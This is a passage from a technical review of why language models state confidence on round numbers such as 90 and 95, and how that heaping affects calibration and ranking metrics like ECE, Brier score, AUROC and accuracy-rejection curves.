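By this measure, most models round their numbers about as much as survey respondents do, and more than practised forecasters do. The best reasoning models round less than any of the human groups, at least on questions they can answer by calculation.

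Answers to the survival question peaked at 50 and were otherwise spread over the whole scale, whereas in the quizzes a single value near the top made up between 36% and 68% of a model's reports. Part of this difference comes from the questions. A model that gets about four fifths of its answers right should report high confidence most of the time, while people of different ages and health should give a wide range of survival chances.

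The choice among the high values is harder to attribute to the questions. Survey respondents prefer multiples of ten to other multiples of five, even near the top of the scale, where the Israelis who rated their own health chose 100 far more often than 95. But GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B reported 95 more often than any other confidence. People who round coarsely would rarely choose 95, so these models are not simply copying the rounding habits recorded in surveys. They may instead be copying a conventional phrase such as "95% sure", or avoiding a claim of complete certainty.

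The human histograms also combine answers from thousands of people who each answered the same question once, while a model's histogram shows one model's answers to thousands of questions. Pooling hides individual habits. For example, the six models in Dai and Wang's study had their main peaks at 90, 95 or 100, two models at each, so a combined histogram would show three moderate peaks even though each model has one dominant value. A closer human comparison is one person's answers to many questions, which Giustinelli and colleagues studied.

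## Where the round numbers come from: token probabilities, number-picking tasks and training

The counts do not show why models favour round numbers. Round numbers may be common in the text that models learn from. In particular, people may usually write "90%" or "95%" when they say how sure they are, and models may reproduce these figures. The further training that companies give a model after it has learned from text may create or strengthen the preference. The way a model splits numbers into tokens and the rule for picking a token from the probabilities may also contribute.

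### Token probabilities

The picking rule is the easiest cause to test. Programs that draw tokens at random have a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the program turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(z of t / T) / Σ exp(z of every token / T)

At a temperature of 1, the program samples tokens using the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token takes all the probability. When Dai and Wang repeated the MMLU questions at a temperature of 1, the round share was still 88.1% for GPT-5.2 and 81.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Whipple's index was still 441 and 407. At a temperature of 0.3, the round shares were 91.4% and 85.2%. Always picking the most likely token raises the round share by only six or seven points compared with a temperature of 1.

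Dai and Wang also looked at the five most likely tokens at the point where two open models write their confidence. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, where 5 of the 21 whole numbers are multiples of five, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%.

The 92.4% figure for Maverick may be a share of the top five tokens' combined probability. It cannot be a share of all the probability, because random draws at a temperature of 1 would then produce at least 92.4% round numbers, and they produced 81.4%. If it is a share of the top five, those tokens account for at most 0.814 / 0.924 = 88% of the total probability. At least 12% is on less likely tokens, which is one reason that averaging over token probabilities may recover some detail.

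Dai and Wang's 94.1% for Qwen3-235B has a different problem, which is that it is unclear what the figure measures. Qwen3 models write numbers one digit at a time. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) observed Qwen3-4B write 17 as a 1 followed by a 7. The first token of 95 is then 9, so a count at that step cannot show how often the last digit is 0 or 5, and Dai and Wang describe only one step.

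How models split numbers into tokens is probably not the main cause of heaping. Llama 4 models have a single token for each number up to 999, while Qwen3 models split numbers into digits, yet their shares of round numbers are similar (88.7% and 90.1% for the two Llama models, 92.1% and 95.3% for the two Qwen models).

The temperature test and the Llama figure show that the preference is in the model's own probabilities. Dai and Wang attribute it to how often number tokens occur in training text, but they did not count numbers in any text, and other causes would produce the same result. A model would also put most of its probability on tokens such as 95 and 90 if it rounded a more precise estimate, gave a default answer, or had learned the preference in later training.

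### Numbers in training text

Text frequency affects some of the numbers that models write. In many collections of real-world figures, small digits come first more often than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The digit d comes first in a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of the numbers, which is about 30% for 1 but under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte public training corpus were skewed. They then gave models seven kinds of numerical problem whose correct answers contain each digit equally often. The digits in the models' answers were skewed in much the same way as those in the corpus.

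However, this skew cannot explain verbalized confidence, because it favours numbers that begin with 1, and most confidences in the quiz studies begin with 9. If text frequency causes the heaping, it must be the frequency of numbers in particular contexts, such as sentences in which people say how sure they are.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the confidence levels reported by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B with the percentages in Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and school reading tests, and suggests that the models copy the way people exaggerate in conversation. Imitation would also fit the peaks at 95. But similar histograms are weak evidence of copying, since a model that was simply overconfident would also report mostly high numbers.

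Round numbers in a question can also change a model's answer. Shaikh and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between stocks and varied the percentage loss in the question from 0 to 100. The probability that it chose stock A should have fallen steadily as the loss grew, but it peaked at multiples of ten. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) likewise reports that models' probabilities depend heavily on how common the numbers in a prompt are. Models evidently process common numbers differently from rare ones, but these results do not show which numbers a model will write.

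### Picking a number at random

If models had a fixed liking for round-number tokens, it should also appear when they pick a number for no reason. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested this by asking open models for a random whole number from 1 to N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Most earlier researchers repeated the request and counted the answers. Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly:

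P(n) = Σ over spellings of n [P(the tokens that spell n) × P(the model stops after them)]

The two spellings are the number with and without a leading space, which are often different tokens. Without the second factor, the probability of 1 would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

The study covers 18 model lines of up to 8 billion parameters. For 15 of them, it compares a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a tuned model, which its developer has trained further to follow instructions. Before the request, the base models received two worked examples with the answers 4 and 9, because a base model may not answer a bare request. In the paired comparison, the tuned models received the request as a chat message and continued from the word "Answer".

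Ansari then divided the probability of a set of numbers by the probability the set would have if all N numbers were equally likely. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The table gives medians across models. The first four rows exclude 1 and N, which have their own rows.

| Set of numbers | Models | N = 20 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of ten | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
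| Other multiples of five | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of five | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 1 and N | Base | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1 and N | Tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The columns for 20 and 30 depend on very few numbers (10 is the only multiple of ten between 1 and 20), so the last column is the most informative. Its medians imply a round share of roughly 20% for base models, the share expected without digit preference, and about 2% for tuned models. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, larger tuned models from one of the same families, gave multiples of five for at least 92% of their quiz confidences.

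The low ratios for tuned models partly reflect concentration on a few answers. Tuning made the answers of all 15 models less uniform, and at N = 30 the tuned Gemma 3 4B put practically all of its probability on 17. A model that almost always answers 42, the most common favourite at N = 100, has a ratio near 0 for any set without 42, whether or not it avoids round numbers. Some tuned models also did not avoid fives. At N = 30, four of the 15 had 15 or 25 as their most likely answer. Still, the tuned models clearly did not favour round numbers overall, whereas they do when they state a confidence.

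Commercial models behave similarly. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 100 separate requests for each combination of model, language and temperature. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80% of the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10. When the range was 1 to 100, the most common answers were 37, 47 and 73.

People's preferences also depend on the task. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across their study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, almost three times the 10% expected if people chose all ten digits equally often. By contrast, survey respondents who estimate the chance of an event mostly choose multiples of ten.

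Round numbers are presumably common in the text that base models learn from, yet these models put no extra probability on multiples of ten when they pick a number at random. The overall frequency of round numbers in text therefore can't by itself explain why models favor them when stating confidence. Frequency in context could still matter, if people mostly write 90 or 95 when they state confidence and 7 or 37 when they pick a number. Using a number bias measured through random picks to correct confidence scores would push the correction in the wrong direction.

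### Inside the network: 17 or 15

Huang and Liu searched for the parts of a network that influence which number it chooses. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which tends to answer 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. The network has 36 layers, which contain thousands of neurons, units whose activation is a single number. Huang and Liu selected one neuron from the last quarter of the layers. When they set its activation to zero in requests for a number from 1 to 40, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77% on wordings they had not used in the search. Setting any one of 100 random neurons to zero raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.003.

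Huang and Liu then traced the effect of a single edit. For one wording, the model gave 17 a probability of about 60% and 15 about 40%. When they raised the neuron's activation just before the model answered, the answer changed to 15. The model wrote 1 first either way, and they removed the edit before the model processed that 1. The effect persisted in intermediate results that the network stores for earlier positions. Restoring part of the original stored results from two later layers removed about 68% of the shift and returned the answer to 17.

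The last digit of a number can therefore depend on information the network computed before writing the first digit. This could also be true of the 5 in a confidence of 95, but Huang and Liu did not study confidences.

Their experiments do not explain why the model tends to choose 17. With another prompt wording, which made 17 much more probable than the alternatives, a slightly stronger version of the same edit moved the probabilities in the same direction but did not change the answer. They also copied the neuron's natural activation between prompts that asked for an ordinary choice and prompts that asked for a uniform one. On average, this closed less than 2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Editing the neuron can change the choice, but its natural activation explains little of how the choice varies with the instruction.

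### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Ansari's comparison shows that later training can change which numbers a model favours, but picking a number differs from judging one's own answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the verbalized confidence of base and tuned models, using 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Small base models often gave 8 or 10 for most questions, while larger base models used more values. Tuned models often reported higher confidence than base models, and their average ECE was 0.287, against 0.191 for base models.

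Reports can thus cluster on a few values without instruction tuning. But the base models, unlike the tuned models, had seen two worked examples that included confidence scores. These examples may have contributed to the clustering, since Zhang and colleagues also found that examples with identical scores make a model's reports cluster on fewer values. Their scale is also too short to show much digit preference, since its only multiples of five are 0, 5 and 10. There seems to be no published comparison of how often base and tuned models give round numbers on a scale from 0 to 100.

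Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It could in principle remove heaping if the score rewarded accurate confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined why this does not happen by itself. They first had three models answer each of a set of maths questions ten times. All three stated a few high confidences most of the time, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of the reports were below 0.5. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward

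R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used few distinct values for each question. The model had shifted its reports among a few common values without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy differed by 39.1% between two sets of maths problems, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

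Wang and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for that value, and J the average expected reward over all values. The training changes the score behind cᵢ in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

A value that the model almost never states therefore receives almost no push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.60 with probability 0.01. Stating 0.60 is better because its expected penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.3625 for 0.95, but the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.121 = 0.0012. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.061 = 0.031, about 25 times as large.

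A reward based on squared error does little to discourage rounding. If the true chance is 93%, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.93 lowers the expected reward by only 0.02² = 0.0004. This explains why heaping persists, but not how it began. Training with such a reward may lower confidence that is far too high by default and still leave the reports on multiples of five. Reinforcement learning does not always produce heaping. Developers use it heavily for reasoning models, whose round shares on the LifeEval questions ranged from 18.0% to 98.8%.

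### How a model computes its stated confidence

A model can give a default answer without assessing the case, so it matters whether it does assess it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. They found that the network gathers information about the answer at the line break just after it, before processing the request for a rating, and retrieves that information when it writes the rating. When the researchers replaced the information at the line break with information from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

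The information at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while the answer's token probabilities explained only 10%. The ratings therefore depended on the case, which is evidence against a pure default in this model. It is less clear whether the model rounds a finer belief, as Anna does, or has only a coarse one, like Carla. A researcher could test this by checking whether the information at the line break still separates right answers from wrong ones when their ratings are the same.

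*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities distinguishes right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does. A default answer can therefore leave out useful information that is present in the token probabilities. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the network represents its stated confidence and its actual chance of being right in unrelated directions, which may explain the gap.

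Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of such high reports in two tuned 3-billion-parameter models. For questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, they replaced the wrong answer with the right one and compared the network's activity with each answer. In the cases they selected, the right answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high confidence. They traced this preference mainly to a small group of components in the middle and late layers. Removing under 0.6% of the network's connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. The method cannot explain digit preference, because it compares high numbers with low ones, and nearly all of them are multiples of five.

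Replacing the activity of ten of these components with an average reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161 on one set of questions. The intervention may only have replaced a high default confidence with a low one. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% confidence for every question would have similar scores, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

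## What rounding does to calibration and ranking scores: derivation and re-scored data

A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 83% but reports 80% loses some accuracy. If the forecaster's unrounded probabilities are well calibrated, a short formula gives the loss. Comparing that loss with the errors in models' reports shows how much of those errors rounding could explain.

### The cost of rounding for a calibrated reporter

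Let q be the reporter's belief, r the rounded report, and y the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). The squared error of the report has three parts:

(r − y)² = (q − y)² + (r − q)² + 2 × (r − q) × (q − y)

The first part is the squared error of the unrounded belief. The third averages to zero for a calibrated reporter, because events to which she gives a chance q happen in a fraction q of cases. Rounding therefore raises the Brier score by the average of (r − q)². Suppose she rounds to the nearest point on a grid with step h, and her beliefs fall evenly between grid points. Then r − q is equally likely to take any value from −h/2 to h/2, and

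average of (r − q)² = h² / 12

Rounding to the nearest five points (h = 0.05) adds 0.0002 to the Brier score, and rounding to the nearest ten adds 0.0008. The average Brier score in the Good Judgment Project was 0.153, more than 700 times the increase from rounding to the nearest five.

The formula roughly matches the results researchers got when they coarsened those forecasts. With seven equal bins, h is 1/7 and the predicted rise is 0.0017, or 1.1% of 0.153. The observed median rise was 1.2%. With two bins, the formula predicts a rise of 13.6%, but the observed median was higher, at 22.1%, because many forecasts were at or near 0 and 100, and rounding moved these by almost half a bin.

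Rounding to the nearest five worsens the average score by too little to detect in most datasets. In a single case, the third part of the error is usually much larger than the second. For beliefs near 90%, the third part has a standard deviation of about 0.009, over 40 times the average effect of rounding. In about one in five sets of 1,000 questions, the rounded reports would score better than the unrounded ones by luck. A researcher would need roughly 7,000 questions for the average effect to reach twice its standard error. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *precision of sets of forecasts*, reports that in practice, rounding makes the score swing up and down in small datasets instead of getting steadily worse.

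Rounding hardly affects ECE either, except at the ends of the scale. Reports of 90 come from beliefs between 87.5% and 92.5%. If those beliefs are evenly distributed, they average 90%, and so does a calibrated reporter's accuracy. Even if beliefs at the top of this range are twice as common as at the bottom, the average is only 0.3 points above 90%. But reports of 100 come from beliefs between 97.5% and 100%, which average 98.75% if evenly distributed, so a calibrated reporter who rounds will seem overconfident by 1.25 points at 100. Rounding to the nearest five moves a belief by at most 2.5 points, so it can add at most 0.025 to ECE, however the beliefs are distributed.

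The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to rounding than the Brier score. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reporter gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower is better. Rounding 52% to 50% raises the expected score by 0.0008, while rounding 97% to 95% raises it by 0.0049. The expected Brier score rises equally in both cases. Rounding 98% to 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite if the event doesn't happen, because p is then 0.

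If a calibrated reporter rounds to the nearest five, about 1.25% of her reports of 100 will be wrong, so the chance of at least one error in 100 such reports is 72%. To avoid the infinite log score that such an error produces, an analyst can replace 100 with a value such as 99 or 99.9 before scoring. The penalty for an error is then 4.6 or 6.9, so the result depends partly on which value the analyst chooses.

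### Gaps too large for rounding

Dai and Wang report how often each model was right when it gave its most common confidence. The table compares these figures with each model's accuracy on all questions. Both are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Most common value | Accuracy at that value | Gap | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 85% | 10 points | 79% |
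| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 79% | 11 points | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 83% | 12 points | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 76% | 14 points | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 79% | 21 points | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 71% | 29 points | 64% |

If GPT-5.2 had calibrated beliefs and rounded them to the nearest five, it would be right on at least 92.5% of the questions where it reported 95. Its accuracy on those questions was 85%. Rounding alone could produce Qwen3-30B's gap between confidence and accuracy only if the rounding steps were at least 58 points wide. Both models' gaps must therefore come mainly from overconfident beliefs or default answers.

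The last column helps distinguish these two. The six models were only 3 to 7 points more accurate at their most common value than overall, so that value is not a pure default, but it carries little information about the question.

The breakdown by question set looks unreliable, however. For all six models, the gap is exactly four points larger on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points larger on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same differences for six models. The argument about rounding still holds even if these figures are fairly far off, because rounding to the nearest five cannot produce a gap above 2.5 points.

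Michael and colleagues' LifeEval results support the same conclusion with better data, because the accuracy figures come from life tables and hardly depend on chance. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy.

| Model | Round share | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% | −0.4 points | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% | 2.8 points | 0.031 |
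| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 9.8 points | 0.098 |
| o3 | 69.8% | −0.1 points | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.1% | −1.4 points | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | −4.2 points | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 18.5 points | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 5.3 points | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10.4 points | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 11.5 points | 0.142 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 100% | 26.8 points | 0.267 |

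The models that round most tend to have the highest ECE, but rounding to the nearest five could account for at most 0.025 of it. Frequent rounding is also a poor guide to how badly a model is calibrated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded nine times out of ten but had less than half the ECE of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded about half the time. Among the four models that always gave multiples of five, ECE ranged from 0.085 to 0.267.

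### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Rounding adds little to the true calibration error, but heaps can make the measured error depend on where the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three confidence values:

| Confidence | Reports | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| 95 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 100 | 200 | 176 | 88% |

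The usual ten bins have edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and a report of exactly 0.90 lies on an edge. If it counts as part of the top bin, all 1,000 reports share that bin. Their average confidence is 94.0% and their accuracy is 93.2%, so

ECE = |0.932 − 0.940| = 0.008

If 0.90 counts as part of the bin below, the 90s are on their own and the 95s and 100s share the top bin, with an average confidence of 96.7% and an accuracy of 92.7%. Then

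ECE = 0.4 × |0.94 − 0.90| + 0.6 × |0.927 − 0.967| = 0.016 + 0.024 = 0.040

The model is underconfident when it reports 90 and overconfident when it reports 100. Most of this error cancels if the two values share a bin, but not if they fall in separate bins. The next table shows the results of several common binning rules.

| Rule | Values that share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | 90, 95 and 100 | 0.008 |
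| 10 bins, 0.90 in the top bin | 90, 95 and 100 | 0.008 |
| 10 bins, 0.90 in the bin below | 95 and 100 | 0.040 |
| 10 bins, plus a separate bin for 1.0 | 90 and 95 | 0.040 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 95 and 100 | 0.040 |
| One bin for each value | None | 0.040 |

The rule for assigning scores that fall exactly on a bin edge hardly matters when scores are finely graded, because few land there, but it can move 40% of the data to a different bin when reports are heaped. Published definitions differ. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts 0.90 in the lower bin. Michael and colleagues do the same in their formula, but the labels on their calibration plots put 0.90 in the upper bin. They also give reports of exactly 1.0 a separate bin, which is sensible when many models report complete certainty.

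Two general facts explain when bins matter. Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, because it can only undo cancellation. And whatever the bins,

ECE ≥ |average confidence − overall accuracy|

with equality if the model is overconfident in every bin, or underconfident in every bin. Claude Haiku 3 is an example. Its average confidence on LifeEval was 26.8 points above its accuracy and its ECE was 0.267, so nearly all of its error was in one direction and other bins would have given much the same figure. The average confidence of o3 almost equalled its accuracy, so its ECE of 0.029 consists of errors in both directions, and wider bins could have hidden most of it.

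*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows the same contrast. Going from 5 bins to 20 raised the average ECE of a model's published confidence scores from 0.133 to 0.156, or only 17%. After a recalibration that removed about half of the error, the same change raised the average ECE from 0.065 to 0.090, or 38%. The better calibrated a model is on average, the more its ECE depends on the bins.

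The number of bins can also change a comparison between methods. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares recalibrated verbalized confidence with a probe, a small program that estimates from a network's internal activity whether an answer is right. On the same 842 questions, verbalized confidence had a clearly lower ECE with 15 bins (0.037 against 0.050), but the two were almost equal with 10 bins (0.033 against 0.034).

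Dai and Wang tested two kinds of bins on MMLU. Equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the scale, and equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of reports. With ten bins of each kind, the results were:

| Model | Equal-width ECE | Equal-mass ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.078 |

Both columns use the same answers and confidences from the models. GPT-5.2's ECE was lower with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. If it had been overconfident in every equal-width bin, its equal-width ECE would have been the lowest that any binning could give, so it must have been underconfident in at least one of them. Equal-mass bins probably gave the lower figure because they group together the few low reports, which equal-width bins keep apart.

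Using 20 equal-width bins instead of 10 also raised GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.102 (24%) and Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.145 (26%). However, the paper's text puts the change for GPT-5.2 at about 13%, and another of its tables gives GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU as 0.07, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

Equal-mass bins are also ill-defined for heaped reports. GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of 95 on 40.8% of the MMLU questions, but each of ten equal-mass bins should hold 10%. The analyst must either split identical reports among several bins or accept bins of very different sizes.

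Splitting tied reports across bins makes ECE depend on their order. In the example with three values, ten equal-mass bins hold 100 reports each, so four bins contain 90s, four contain 95s and two contain 100s. If the wrong answers are spread evenly within each heap, ECE is 0.040. If all the wrong answers at 90 fall in one bin, the four bins have accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 76%, and their average gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 4 to 11 points. If the same also happens at 95, ECE reaches 0.098. This can happen in practice because a program may leave tied reports in dataset order, and many datasets group questions by subject.

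The natural remedy is one bin for each distinct value:

ECE = Σ (n_v / N) × |accuracy at v − v|

Here n_v is the number of reports with the value v. This version of ECE doesn't require choosing bin edges or splitting identical reports between bins. Errors at different values can't cancel out, so it is at least as high as the ECE from any binning rule that keeps identical reports together.

When each reported value has its own bin, values with few reports have noisy accuracies, and ECE counts that noise as error. This is a minor problem for heaped reports. With ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy on 1,000 questions would have an ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone. With one bin for each of the 23 values that GPT-5.2 used on MMLU, the ECE would be about the same, because most reports fall on three values. Separate bins work less well for a model like Gemini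 2.5 Pro, which spread its reports over so many values that most bins would be nearly empty. In either case, a table of each value with its count and accuracy lets readers compute ECE with any bins they like.

### Ties and AUROC

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of 0, but *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that this constant confidence is useless for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

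The comparison of verbalized confidence with a probe shows a milder form of this problem. The models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* answered only 28% of the 842 questions correctly, and recalibration moved most of the verbalized confidences close to that figure. In nine of the ten test conditions, none exceeded 50%. A standard formula splits the Brier score into calibration and separation:

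Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + a × (1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy, reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy in each bin and a. The formula is exact if all reports in a bin are identical, as they are when each value has its own bin.

| Score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
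|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

Verbalized confidence was slightly better calibrated, but the probe was better overall because it separated right from wrong answers much better.

AUROC measures separation directly, but heaps create many ties. In the earlier example with 90s, 95s and 100s, there are 932 right answers and 68 wrong ones, which make 63,376 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 27% of the pairs and the same confidence in 33%, so

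AUROC = 0.27 + 0.33 / 2 = 0.43

This score is below 0.5 because the answers with the highest confidence are right least often. It would be 0.27 if ties earned no credit and 0.60 if they earned full credit.

The formula in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives ties no credit, so a model that always reports the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5, which the paper describes as the result of random ranking. Standard software gives ties half credit, so the paper's results may well be correct despite the error in its formula.

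Half credit is fair, but it means that information lost in ties lowers the score. The loss compared with a finer score that agrees on all other pairs is

loss = share of tied pairs × (AUROC of the finer score on those pairs − ½)

This gives another way to tell rounding from default answers. Suppose a calibrated reporter rounds, and the beliefs behind one heap are evenly distributed over a range of width h centred on c. Right answers come from slightly higher beliefs than wrong ones, and the unrounded beliefs would rank the tied pairs with

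AUROC = ½ + h / (12 × c × (1 − c))

For rounding to the nearest five, the unrounded beliefs within a heap would have an AUROC of 0.55 at a report of 90, 0.59 at 95, and 0.67 at 100, where the range is only 2.5 points wide. If ties were divided among the three values as in the example, rounding would lower overall AUROC by about 0.03. If a finer score separates right from wrong answers within a heap much better than the unrounded beliefs would, the heap probably contains more than rounded beliefs.

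Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, provide data for such a comparison, although their scores are not verbalized confidences. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate from 0 to 3 how strongly a text supports each possible stance on a topic, such as "favor" or "against". From these ratings they computed a score, a whole number from −3 to 3, for how likely another model's judgement of the stance was to be wrong. On 800 texts about COVID-19, about half of the cases scored −3, and 21% to 24% of the pairs of a right and a wrong judgement had tied scores. A second score, computed from the same model's token probabilities, had about 790 distinct values.

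The AUROC of the seven-value score was about 0.095 lower than that of the finer score, and tied pairs accounted for 67% to 73% of the difference. On those pairs, the finer score had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. When Sabbaghan and Caragea used the finer score only to break ties, the AUROC of the seven-value score rose from 0.71–0.73 to 0.77–0.79. The model's token probabilities therefore helped distinguish cases that it had given the same rating.

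But a score with few values is not always worse, because ties only matter if a better score could have separated the tied cases. On the three other datasets, the seven-value score had the higher AUROC, and the two scores' averages over all four datasets were almost equal (0.760 against 0.761). The two scores came from different prompts and calculations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer values.

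*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorts the continuous scores of competing methods into five categories before comparing them with verbalized confidence. This makes the comparison fairer to methods that produce few distinct values, but it also removes any practical advantage of finer scores.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

Many users want a model to answer only when it is confident enough and to pass the other cases to a person. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well this works by plotting accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected. A larger area under the curve is better.

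A model that uses eight confidence values allows only a few thresholds, so the curve has only a few real points, and the analyst has to decide how to fill in the rest. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next real point. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area under the curve both ways for five methods with Qwen3-32B, averaged over four datasets.

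| Method | Share on five most common values | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 100% | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Verbalized confidence | 92% | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Verbalized confidence for the two best guesses | 93% | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four sampled confidences | 45% | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the answer | 0% | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

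Consistency sampling, the method in the first row, fell from first place to last. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also fell from first to last of four methods, and its score dropped from 0.814 to 0.703. The token probability of the answer has so many distinct values that the choice of interpolation made no difference.

Most of the inflation probably comes from the right-hand end of the curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the user rejects every case. Consistency sampling gives its highest score whenever all four samples agree, which can cover most of the dataset. Suppose it does so for 80% of cases and is right in 70% of them. The last real point of the curve is then at 20% rejection and 70% accuracy. A straight line from there to 100% accuracy adds a triangle with an area of

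½ × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12

This is close to the actual drop of 0.125. No user could achieve the accuracies on that line, because the score cannot show which of the tied cases are wrong.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that researchers often compute this area with a general-purpose scikit-learn function that joins points with straight lines. They recommend that everyone use stepwise interpolation instead. Stepwise interpolation is slightly too strict if users are willing to reject some of the tied cases at random. Sabbaghan and Caragea allow for random rejection by giving each tied case the average error rate of its group. This keeps accuracy constant within the highest heap, as stepwise interpolation does, but in lower heaps it counts the gradual improvement that random rejection would achieve.

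Having few thresholds can also force users to reject many correct answers to avoid a few errors. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy on the remaining sentences when the user rejected the 23.6% with the lowest verbalized confidence. To get above 98%, the user had to reject 39.7%, because the next threshold removed 140 more sentences that all had the same confidence. The accuracies imply that about 7 of those 140 answers were wrong and 133 were right. A finer score, such as one based on the token probabilities of the digits, could offer a threshold in between.

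The problem is worst when the largest heap is at the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right on only 79% of the quiz questions where it reported 100. A user who needs 90% accuracy cannot get it by raising the threshold, since no report is higher than 100.

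## Importance weights in tests of explanations

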